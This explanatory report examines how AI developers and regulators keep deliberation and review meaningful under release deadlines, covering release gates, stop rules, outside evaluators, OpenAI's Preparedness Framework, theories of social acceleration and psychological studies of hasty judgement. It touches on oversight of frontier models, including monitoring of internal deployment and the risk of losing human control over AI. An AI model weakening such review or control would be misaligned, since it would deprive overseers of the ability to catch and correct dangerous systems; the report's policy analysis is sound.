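# How Institutions Keep Deliberation and Review Under Time Pressure in AI Development and Deployment

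## What deliberation and review are, and where the deadlines come from

Institutions that approve risky things usually have to decide by a set date. A drug regulator owes the manufacturer an answer, a space agency has a launch window, and a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) has a planned release date for its next model. Researchers who study organisations have long asked whether people can still weigh evidence and hear objections as a deadline approaches. The question now has practical importance in AI, where developers release new frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) several times a year, and the people who test and approve them often have days where they once had months. Some researchers, officials and company heads want rules that give reviewers more time. Others answer that delay has drawbacks and harms people too, and that a longer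 review is not always better.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in six days. The automated tests are complete. The biologists who are checking whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus want two more weeks. An outside evaluator got access four days ago and has found odd behaviour that it cannot yet explain. A rival will probably launch within the month. Someone has to decide whether to keep the release date.

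Deliberation is the weighing of evidence, alternatives and objections before a decision, while the decision can still change. A Monday night meeting is not deliberation if everyone there already knows that the model will be released. Review is the examination of a proposed action by someone with the standing to object to it, delay it or stop it. The biologists are reviewers if their "not yet" reaches the person who decides, but a colleague who tries the model out of curiosity is not. The review window is the time between a reviewer's first access to the thing reviewed and the decision. The outside evaluator's window is ten days, even if the company has been building the model for a year.

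Rules written beforehand can leave less to decide at the Monday meeting. A release gate is a point that a model or product may not pass until it meets stated conditions, such as "no release before the biology tests are complete". A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, on which work or release must halt, such as "if the model gives a novice working instructions, we stop". An unfinished test holds the model back at a gate, but under a stop rule work continues until somebody finds the problem that triggers the rule. The default at the deadline determines whether the action goes ahead or waits if the reviewers have not finished when time runs out. Many organisations never write this default down, which favours the launch because it has a date and a team behind it and the unfinished test does not.

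### From training run to release

Much of what outsiders know about how a frontier model moves through development and deployment comes from the companies' own rulebooks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the order of steps in the 2025 version is still a fair guide to the process.

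Training comes first, before any customer is waiting for the model, so there is time to think, though halting a run can leave very expensive computers without their planned work. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Several senior managers would examine the documents and each could veto the run, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause by default. OpenAI had begun to apply these guidelines and expected to revise them.

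The older framework also has a stop rule for this stage. If a model reaches the danger level OpenAI calls Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, so the strength of the rule depends a good deal on who judges the draft standard. OpenAI first gave a model a Critical rating on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, for its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

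Next the company's own staff start to use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used there first. In April 2025 they found that governance of this step "appears absent". That is out of date for at least OpenAI, which by November 2026 listed tests of alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) and close monitoring as safeguards for internal use in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The timing problem that Stix and colleagues raised remains, because the model may already have been used for weeks to write the company's code and help with its research before it reaches a gate at public release.

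OpenAI tests models for release at two speeds. Every model covered by its framework goes through automated tests, which have preset scores that suggest a dangerous level of capability. The company said it relies on these tests because of the "faster cadence" of its releases. Slower work, which it calls deep dives, can include experts attacking the model, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outsiders. Staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses the level called High, for instance because it could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, a Safeguards Report must also explain what would prevent the harm. Under the framework, OpenAI cannot deploy such a model until the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

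Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices, become involved at about this point. OpenAI commits to including them only where it thinks deeper testing is warranted and where outside testers are "available and feasible". One of the best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for capability tests before the model's release in September 2026. Its staff used five tasks, called the evaluation preliminary, and did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. An evaluator in that position can object but has no power to stop the release.

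An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside the developer, so it can start work before a model is finished. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the initial partners.

The findings go to a committee. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. The company's leadership appoints its members for a year at a time. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". That clause is defensible because without it a committee could block a harmless model forever by never finishing its review. But it also means that if the group runs out of time, the people launching the model decide what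 happens by default. Only the board can reverse their decision.

Review continues after release. OpenAI is to re-examine its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that one is failing, and it has a fast track for urgent risks, where acting quickly can be the cautious choice. The company treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) has to deliberate more before release, because it can't recall them afterward, whereas it could restrict or withdraw a model that ran only on its own computers.

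### Where the deadlines come from

Many deadlines come from competition. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a company with the best model can use it to automate its own research and extend its lead. Under that dynamic, a company that delays by a few weeks loses more than a few weeks' sales. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI similarly argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has reason to stress this because it is asking for rules that would bind its rivals, but the incentive is easy to believe.

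Competition can affect the requirements for releasing a model as well as the release date. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

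Investors are another source of deadline pressure. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, described Anthropic preparing what could be the largest share offering ever while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) noted that the offering had taken place by November 20. A company about to sell shares has reason to show new products on time, but also to avoid a public accident. Chan and Huamani report no test that the offering cut short, so the pressure here is only an inference from the company's incentives.

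Customers plan around announced dates, and delays hurt some of them. For example, the cybersecurity skills that worry reviewers also help people protect vulnerable systems, so another month of testing is another month in which defenders can't use the model. Anyone who wants a longer review has to weigh its benefits against the harm of waiting.

Laws can also create time pressure. A statutory clock gives an authority a fixed time to answer an application, which puts the reviewer under a deadline. The new AI laws mostly place duties on developers instead. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with sections on model reporting and incident response. These duties can add work before a launch without adding time to do it.

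The newest source of deadlines is AI itself, which speeds up the research that produces the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Two weeks later, another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models were improving rapidly at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities were getting harder to measure.

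Outsiders cannot fully check the Anthropic estimate, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even at the low end of the estimate, a delay sets a model back further than it used to. If rivals also work at double the old speed, a model held in review for six weeks falls as far behind as one held for twelve weeks did before. At 1.3 times the old speed, six weeks in review is equivalent to nearly eight.

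AI could in principle speed up reviewers as much as developers, but so far it seems not to. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests and judging arguments are a large part of a reviewer's job, while the strong gains have been in coding, which is a large part of building the next model.

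### Four ways a review can run short

People who complain that a decision came "too fast" may mean that too little time passed, that reviewers had too few hours to work, that the evidence came too late, or that someone had decided before the review began. A regulator, a launch team and an AI company can each have a different one of these problems, and fixing one may not fix another.

Elapsed time matters because hiring more people cannot speed up the production of some evidence. Cells in a laboratory dish grow at their own rate, and a fault that appears only after two weeks of continuous use takes two weeks to find. Reviewers who need such evidence must have a longer window or earlier access.

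A review needs reviewer hours as well as calendar time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or some 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Fourteen people could put in the same hours in ten business days, if METR could spare them and the interviews and data requests could all run at the same time. A three-month window is also little use if nobody has time to read the results. This is why the size of safety teams matters, and why there was a dispute in August 2026 over OpenAI's preparedness team, which works on catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI said that it remained, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

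A review with enough time and staff can still fail if evidence arrives late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but sixteen weeks is a long delay for an early warning. Waiting longer before release can help, but not when the evidence comes only from wide use. In that case, it may be better to release the model to a few people first, watch closely, and keep the power to withdraw it.

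The remaining failure is the hardest to see from outside. The reviewers have enough time, staff and data, but their findings can't change the decision because the company has already announced the launch date and sold the product to its largest customers. The records look much like those of a real review. A fair test is to ask what finding would have changed the outcome, and whether anyone wrote it down before the results came in. More time doesn't help here, but a stop rule or a written default to delay the launch might, provided that it binds the person who wants to launch.

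## The argument that speed erodes judgement, and its critics

People complained that modern life moves too fast for thought long before language models existed. *High-Speed Society* (2009), an anthology edited by Hartmut Rosa and William Scheuerman, includes essays on the subject from before the Second World War by the historian Henry Adams, the sociologist Georg Simmel and the philosopher John Dewey. The complaint's age is a reason for caution, since every generation may feel that its own pace is uniquely unbearable. Rosa instead takes the repetition as a sign that the pace keeps rising. He, Scheuerman and the political theorist Sheldon Wolin turned the complaint into an argument about institutions. If they are right, adding a few staff to an AI review board won't solve the problem.

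### Three kinds of acceleration

Rosa, a sociologist at the University of Jena in Germany, defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. The quantity can be kilometres travelled, jobs held in a working life, or things done in a day. *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book on the subject, uses this definition to separate three processes that writers on speed tend to treat as one.

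Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of processes that have a goal, such as transport, production and communication. Rosa includes administration and decision-making. The acceleration of social change means that new habits, jobs and institutions replace old ones more and more often. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more into each day by hurrying, cutting the rests between tasks, or doing several at once. All three can happen at an AI company in one week: software writes the code faster, a new release forces customers to relearn their work, and the safety staff read test results during a meeting about something else. Rosa also argues that these processes reinforce one another, because people whose circumstances keep changing demand still faster lives and technology.

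Social change is the hardest of these to measure. Rosa repeats the popular figures that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13, and the internet took barely four to reach 50 million connections. He doesn't think they settle the matter, because social scientists have never agreed on what counts as a unit of social change. He prefers the philosopher Hermann Lübbe's idea of the "contraction of the present". Lübbe's "present" is the period during which people can still use past experience to predict what will happen. When it contracts, experience goes out of date sooner.

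An evaluator who learned last year which tests catch dangerous behaviour in AI models is relying on this year's models to behave roughly the same way. If they don't, the evaluator has to relearn the job while doing it, and a review window that was long enough last year may now be too short.

Rosa also tries to explain why people run short of time despite owning so many time-saving machines. His explanation is mostly arithmetic. The time a set of tasks takes is the quantity of work divided by the speed of doing it, so time becomes scarce only when the quantity grows faster than the speed. Doubling the speed halves the time if the quantity stays the same, but if people have to travel three times as far at twice the speed, they spend 50 percent more time travelling. The same arithmetic applies to a safety team. If AI tools let its members read test transcripts twice as fast, but the company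 produces three times as many, the team needs 50 percent more hours to read them.

Rosa's evidence that this happens in ordinary life includes a 1975 American study of 2,406 people. Dishwasher owners spent a minute more at home each day than adults without a dishwasher, and washing machine owners spent four minutes more than adults without a washing machine. This is weak evidence, because people who bought the machines may have had larger families, but it suggests that the machines freed less time than their buyers probably hoped.

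### Institutions out of step

Rosa uses the term "desynchronisation" for what happens when one part of society speeds up and another can't. In a conference abstract, *Social Time and the Problem of Desynchronization* (Rosa, 2012), he writes that not all systems can speed up equally, so whenever one does, the systems connected to it come under time pressure. Financial markets, for instance, move faster than the production and consumption they are supposed to serve. Politics likewise struggles to keep up with technology. Lawmakers get less time to decide each issue, and Rosa thinks existing democratic institutions can no longer steer the changes effectively.

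Wolin had made a similar case in 1997. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, quotes his claim that "political time is out of synch with" the economy and culture, which both depend on replacing old things with new ones. Wolin thought that democratic deliberation needs a slower pace because people bring conflicting considerations to it that are often all legitimate. Nobody can look up the answer, so faster computers and better briefing papers do little to shorten the process. People still have to hear one another out, and some have to accept a result they dislike.

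In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman, a political scientist at Indiana University, pointed out that the traditional separation of powers gives each branch of government a different relation to time. Legislatures debate at length and make general rules for the future, courts judge what has already happened, and executives deal with the present. When events speed up, a statute that took two years to write may be out of date on the day it takes effect. People then turn to the executive because it can act faster. Power shifts to the executive as legislatures hand over broad powers or executives claim them in an emergency, even if nobody argued for the shift.

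AI policy in the United States fits this account fairly well. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act. The federal step he welcomed there was an executive order.

### Leo XIV on judgement and responsibility

Pope Leo XIV (2026) wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) of May 15, that AI systems do not live through experience, mature in relationships, or know from the inside what responsibility means. People therefore have to guide the uses of AI, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. Leo also called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

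He returned to the subject on October 30, speaking at the Vatican to an audience that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Only a small part of the official Italian text, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), concerns pace. He said that those who see AI development merely as a race to win risk watching the finish line and forgetting the people they leave behind. He added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

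Most of the address was about who decides. Leo said that decisions on human life, liberty and the use of force must stay under human oversight that is effective, informed and responsible. He did not argue that informed oversight takes time, although an official who approves a hundred names an hour can't know much about any of them. He said that the most urgent need was probably for institutions, especially international ones, with shared standards and independent oversight, so that people can examine decisions about AI and challenge them, which is close to what this report means by review. If anything, he thought the response to AI was too slow. He told the scientists that people recognise the direction they ought to take but are not doing enough to move forward.

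### The argument in three premises

Put as baldly as possible, the argument that Rosa, Wolin and Scheuerman share looks like this:

1. Good judgement about a serious public decision needs elapsed time.
2. Acceleration takes that time away from the people who have to judge.
3. Institutions cannot win the time back.

If all of these claims are true, decisions about AI will get worse as its development speeds up, however careful the people in charge are. Few theorists would accept every claim on the list. Scheuerman, for example, discusses reforms to liberal democracy, which would be pointless if institutions could never recover any time. But the strong version is still useful because some of its claims could be false while others are true.

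### Whether judgement needs elapsed time

Some judgements clearly don't need much time. A tester who watches a model write a working computer virus can object within a minute. Laboratory studies of time pressure, covered in the next section, show more about how well individuals decide in a hurry. Wolin's point, however, is about groups whose members want different things, and it is hard to deny that hearing them out takes time.

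The best reply to Wolin came from another American political theorist, William Connolly, in *Neuropolitics* (2002). Connolly thought Wolin had overlooked that slow societies are often uniform, so people in them rarely meet anything that would show them that their beliefs about religion, race or the proper place of women are open to dispute. The local hierarchy seems natural because nobody has seen another arrangement. Faster travel, news and migration bring people into contact with other ways of living, and the friction can make them less dogmatic. On this view, speed has given democracies some of the openness that deliberation requires, and even a leisurely debate is worth little if the participants have never had reason to doubt themselves.

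Connolly called the relations between pace, freedom and democracy ambiguous, and Saward complains that he ends with little more than a general call for active citizenship. But his mechanism is easy to recognise in recent AI policy. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a laissez-faire attitude made sense. Then his company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could threaten cybersecurity, and the sudden shock made many of those policymakers more willing to act.

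So Connolly is right that slowness alone doesn't produce good judgement. This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because people may still need weeks to work out what to do next after a shock has made them less dogmatic. Officials who rush through a law the morning after a frightening demonstration have lost their old dogma, but they might adopt a new one just as quickly.

### Whether acceleration takes the time away

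This premise is weaker than it sounds, because by Rosa's own arithmetic technical acceleration frees time unless the amount of work grows even faster, and people have some control over that amount. A company that reads transcripts twice as fast could run the same number of tests and give its reviewers the saved time to think. Competition makes that choice harder, as the sources of AI deadlines suggest, but then the harm comes from competition rather than from faster tools, and an agreement among rivals could in principle repair it. Rules that bind every developer would also help reviewers more than faster tools would.

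Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that how fast AI transforms society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Even if a model can design a drug in a day, the drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. If most of AI's effects arrive this slowly, society has far more time to deliberate than the pace of model releases suggests. Kapoor and colleagues add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its mistaken assumption that capability decides everything, and so concentrate on slowing its progress.

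They also doubt that AI is about to automate its own development. In their first open-ended tests of whether AI agents could do AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, where progress is rapid.

How much slow adoption helps depends on what people need time for. Kapoor and colleagues' case is strong for effects that require a hospital, court or school to change how it works. An attacker who uses a model to break into a bank's network doesn't have to wait for such changes, and Amodei's main example of AI's danger is of this kind. Slow adoption also doesn't lengthen the review before a release. If a company decides on Friday whether to release a model, its reviewers have until Friday, even if most hospitals won't use the model for another five years. Kapoor and colleagues would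 probably agree, since they want societal resilience (the capacity to withstand harm from AI that is already widely available) to become the central defence.

Saward objects on different grounds, arguing that no general rule connects the speed of a problem with a state's ability to handle it. He points out that ageing populations and global warming have developed over decades and have still proved very difficult for democracies, while governments can often regulate fast-moving investment within their borders. These examples are good evidence that having time is not enough, but weaker evidence that lacking it does no harm, because a problem can be hard for several reasons at once.

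### Whether institutions can win it back

Saward thinks that theorists of acceleration write as if politicians could only submit to time pressure. In his view, politicians also announce that a moment has come, declare one period over and another begun, and decide what the public will regard as urgent. A mayor can promise fast action in public, then consult widely and weigh the options carefully behind the scenes. Saward also objects that Rosa, Wolin and others rarely say which kind of democracy they mean. They seem to assume ordinary representative government and then find it too slow. Other designs might cope better, so he treats "slow democracy" as a design problem that people could work on.

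This criticism is the most useful for people who write review rules, though the mayor is perhaps not the best example. Managing the appearance of speed gives a mayor time to consult only until an event such as a flood forces a decision. An institution needs some way to change the deadline itself or to deliberate earlier. Saward grants that the diagnosis he criticises isn't entirely wrong.

One long-established way to move deliberation earlier is for a legislature to debate general rules at length, once, so that an agency can then apply them quickly to each case. Amodei wants this for frontier models, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Under his company's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research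 that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei wants governments to move faster partly so that they can hold companies back until this review is done.

Amodei opens his essay with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down the forest. He accepts that lawmaking is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should rarely use them in haste. But he argues that Congress can take years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that even the early actions under way are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei has an interest here, since his company gains if the same rules bind its competitors, but his argument that lawmaking is too slow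 doesn't depend on his motives.

Scheuerman's worry also applies to the remedy. An agency that can block a model within weeks is part of the executive, and it would hold a power over the industry that Congress would seldom exercise directly. Amodei proposes to limit that power to the four dangers and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This is a sensible but partial answer. It also lets institutions regain some time for deliberation, but only by settling most of the argument before anyone has seen the particular model.

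### The harm that delay does

Delay causes harm just as haste does, often to people who never find out. A patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval doesn't know that a quicker agency would have saved them. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He attributes part of that to an assumption that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. If AI produces many more drugs, and better ones, the same caution will keep more treatments that work from people who need them.

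Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They also think that people who correctly identify the delay caused by clinical trials too often stop there, when they should go on to ask whether drug testing could be faster without becoming worse, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations.

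Both sides have to compare the harm that more review would prevent with the harm that delay would cause. Suppose that *w* more weeks of review have a probability *p* of finding a fault that changes the decision, that catching the fault would prevent harm *H*, and that each week of delay causes harm *c*. The extra review is worth having if *pH* is greater than *wc*. For a drug that would save 100 lives a week, four more weeks of review would mean 400 more deaths. If the review has a one percent chance of catching a fault that would kill 10,000 people, it would save 100 lives on average, and the agency should approve the drug now. If the fault would kill a million people, the review would save 10,000 lives on average, and the agency should wait.

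The sum is crude, because nobody knows *p* for a new kind of model. But it explains why Amodei can consistently want both a faster drug regulator and a new barrier for frontier models. He thinks a frontier model could, at worst, do far more harm than a single drug. People who disagree with him about AI mostly doubt that the harm could be so large, or that more weeks of testing would find the fault. In the same sum, a review that cannot change the decision has a *p* of zero, so it adds delay without any benefit.

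### The Collingridge dilemma

Reviewers can have plenty of time but get it at the wrong stage of a technology's development. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

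Anthropic's account of its policy work illustrates both sides of the dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, the company could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but it couldn't tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a detailed law would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. The company had already seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where the least important items on a fixed list of safety requirements could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. So it supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, and hoped to write more exact rules once there was more evidence. Amodei now considers the risks plain, but he finds government too slow to catch up with them.

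It is hard to say whether the early caution was a mistake. A strict law in 2023 might have aimed at the wrong risks, as he feared, and a legislature that had just passed it might have been reluctant to start again. But waiting for evidence let the industry grow much larger and more important to the economy, which makes any rule harder to pass and enforce.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct. He recommended noticing errors early, limiting the harm an error can do, and not depending on a technology before its effects are clear. This gives AI developers another reason to start with a small release that they can still withdraw.

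## What experiments and studies of firms found about deciding fast

Psychologists have measured how haste reduces accuracy for more than a century. In 1911, Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked them to press a button for the longer or the shorter one. Their accuracy varied systematically with how long they took to answer. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews later work, which found that monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants also trade accuracy for speed.

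These results support the claim that judgement needs time, but only for small decisions by individuals. Findings from studies of companies are more mixed. In one of the best-known studies, the firms that decided fastest also considered more information and more alternatives than the slow ones.

### How haste lowers accuracy

The leading explanation is that people collect evidence a piece at a time and answer once they have enough, and that time pressure makes them answer with less evidence. In 1958 the psychologist Becker tested a version of this using cards that each had a letter printed on them. People could see as many cards as they needed to work out which of several distributions the cards came from.

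Suppose one large deck holds two Ps for every Q, another holds equal numbers of each, and a coin toss decides which deck the dealer uses. Each P dealt multiplies the odds in favour of the first deck by 4/3, and each Q multiplies them by 2/3. A player who accepts odds of 3 to 1 can name the first deck after four Ps in a row, and will be wrong up to a quarter of the time. Requiring odds of 19 to 1 lowers the error rate to at most one in twenty, but the player then needs eleven Ps in a row. Becker's players behaved roughly as this calculation predicts.

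A rival theory held that hurried people mix careful answers with blind guesses, and that haste doesn't make the careful answers less accurate. The psychologist Swensson tested this by asking people which of two tilted rectangles was longer, then excluding the answers that looked like guesses. On the harder comparisons, accuracy still varied with the time taken, so haste seems to harm careful answers too.

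Slower is not always better, because each extra card takes time. The best point to stop depends on what that time is worth. Heitz reports that people in experiments come close to that point, even when it changes from one block of trials to the next, but they practise on many similar trials. A committee that releases a handful of frontier models a year gets much less practice, and may never learn which of its decisions were lucky.

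### First impressions and accountability

The experiments closest to a reviewer's work are about how people form opinions from a series of facts. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (1983), Kruglanski and Freund proposed that time pressure makes people "freeze" on an early judgement and become less aware of other explanations. They ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers.

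In one experiment described in Kruglanski's *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), time pressure strengthened the primacy effect, the tendency to give early information about a person more weight than equally relevant later information. Telling people that they would have to account for their judgements weakened the effect. Kruglanski doesn't say how large these changes were, so we can't tell from his account how much accuracy a reviewer would lose by having one week instead of two.

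Another of the experiments looked at how people estimate the chance that several things will all happen. People tend to overestimate it because they start from the chance of one of them and adjust too little. Time pressure made this mistake worse, and accountability reduced it. If a model has ten independent safeguards and each has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 60 percent. A hurried safety reviewer who starts at 95 percent and comes down a little will badly overrate the system.

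The same team repeated the work on first impressions in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) and reported strong support for their predictions in all three experiments. One experiment varied how much a mistake would harm the person the subjects were judging. Tiredness seems to act much like time pressure. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found that students who had just sat a long final examination relied more on first impressions than rested students did, and that the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. The tired students also asked for fewer pages of material before judging a job applicant.

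People under time pressure were also more confident in their judgements. Kruglanski's explanation is that people who have thought of fewer alternatives have fewer reasons to doubt the one they chose. If he is right, a rushed safety team's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it had enough time.

A deadline can also make reviewers prefer one answer. The psychologists Ditto and Lopez told some people that they had tested positive for an enzyme deficiency, which the researchers had invented, and told others that they had tested negative. Those given bad news took longer to accept that the test was complete. In a later experiment by Ditto and colleagues, people given good news thought the test equally accurate whether false readings were likely or unlikely. These people were not under time pressure, but a launch team with a deadline has an obvious reason to accept a clean test result and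 ask for a rerun of a worrying one.

Findings about hurried individuals may not apply to committees. In 1999 Kelly and Karau studied groups doing a "hidden profile" task, in which each member holds different facts and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) recounts that groups in a hurry tended to do better than groups with ample time, which surprised Kelly and Karau. One possible reason is that urgency kept the discussion on the task.

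### What threats do to organisations

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people, groups and organisations respond to danger in similar ways. They take in less information, through fewer channels. Control passes to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy, and everyone falls back on what they have practised most. On this account, an AI company that learned of a rival's surprise launch might stop consulting its outside biologists, leave the decision to three executives, and run the same tests as last time.

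The thesis is plausible, but Staw and colleagues based it on earlier research, including mid-century experiments on stress, rather than new data. It also doesn't apply to every deadline. Amabile and Conti (1999), who used the theory to study a company that was cutting staff, define a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people expect harm to their vital interests. People at a company that could lose its largest customers to a competitor might expect such harm, but a patent examiner with a routine due date probably wouldn't.

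More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still listed as open questions which kinds of threat make organisations rigid and under what conditions. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, accepts that habitual responses sometimes work but finds them most often harmful when the threat is large, new and unforeseen. A new kind of model behaviour would fit that description better than a late test report.

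The narrowing may be preventable. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and challenge a captain, and the methods of high-reliability organisations such as nuclear plant operators. Both depend on practice before the emergency, so if a company first invites junior staff to object during a crisis, the invitation will probably come too late.

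### The capability trap

Time pressure can also harm later decisions by leaving people too little time to maintain their tools and skills. Repenning and Sterman (2001) call this the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They developed the idea from a study of two improvement programmes at a large carmaker, and report seeing the pattern in almost every organisation they studied, across more than a dozen cases.

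In their model, output equals hours worked multiplied by capability, or how much each hour produces. Maintenance, training and improvement raise capability, but only after a delay, and capability declines without them. When output falls short, managers press for more. Staff first cut their breaks and work longer, then skip maintenance. Output rises at once and capability barely changes for a while, so the shortcut seems to have worked. Later, as machines fail and tools go out of date, output falls short again and managers press harder.

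In this invented example, a team has 200 hours a week to test AI models. It spends 160 hours running tests, at one test an hour, and 40 hours repairing and updating the tests so that they work on new models. Without this maintenance, the team's testing capability falls by 5 percent a week. Before a big launch, the team stops all maintenance and spends all 200 hours running tests.

| Week | Tests with maintenance | Tests without maintenance | Running total gained or lost by skipping it |
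|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 160 | 200 | +40 |
| 5 | 160 | 163 | +105 |
| 6 | 160 | 155 | +100 |
| 10 | 160 | 126 | +5 |
| 11 | 160 | 120 | −35 |

If the launch is five weeks away, skipping maintenance is a good choice for that launch, but another launch usually follows. Going back to the old routine in week 11 would stop the decline but cut that week's output from 120 tests to 96, because the team would have fewer hours for testing and its tools would still be worn out. To regain its old capability, the team would have to spend more than 40 hours a week on maintenance and run even fewer tests for a time, which a manager with a deadline in week 12 is unlikely to accept.

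Repenning and Sterman think managers also learn the wrong lesson. In their example, a manager needs six more hours of work a week from each employee. Under pressure, employees take two of those hours from breaks and web-surfing and the other four from training and improvement, but the manager can't see this. The manager credits the pressure with all six hours, three times its true effect, and concludes that the staff had been lazy.

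Staff help to hide problems. Development engineers at one firm had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". Engineers at another called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each of them hid known faults, hoping somebody else's would be discovered first. Reviewers at the end of such a process get their evidence late, even if they have plenty of time for the review.

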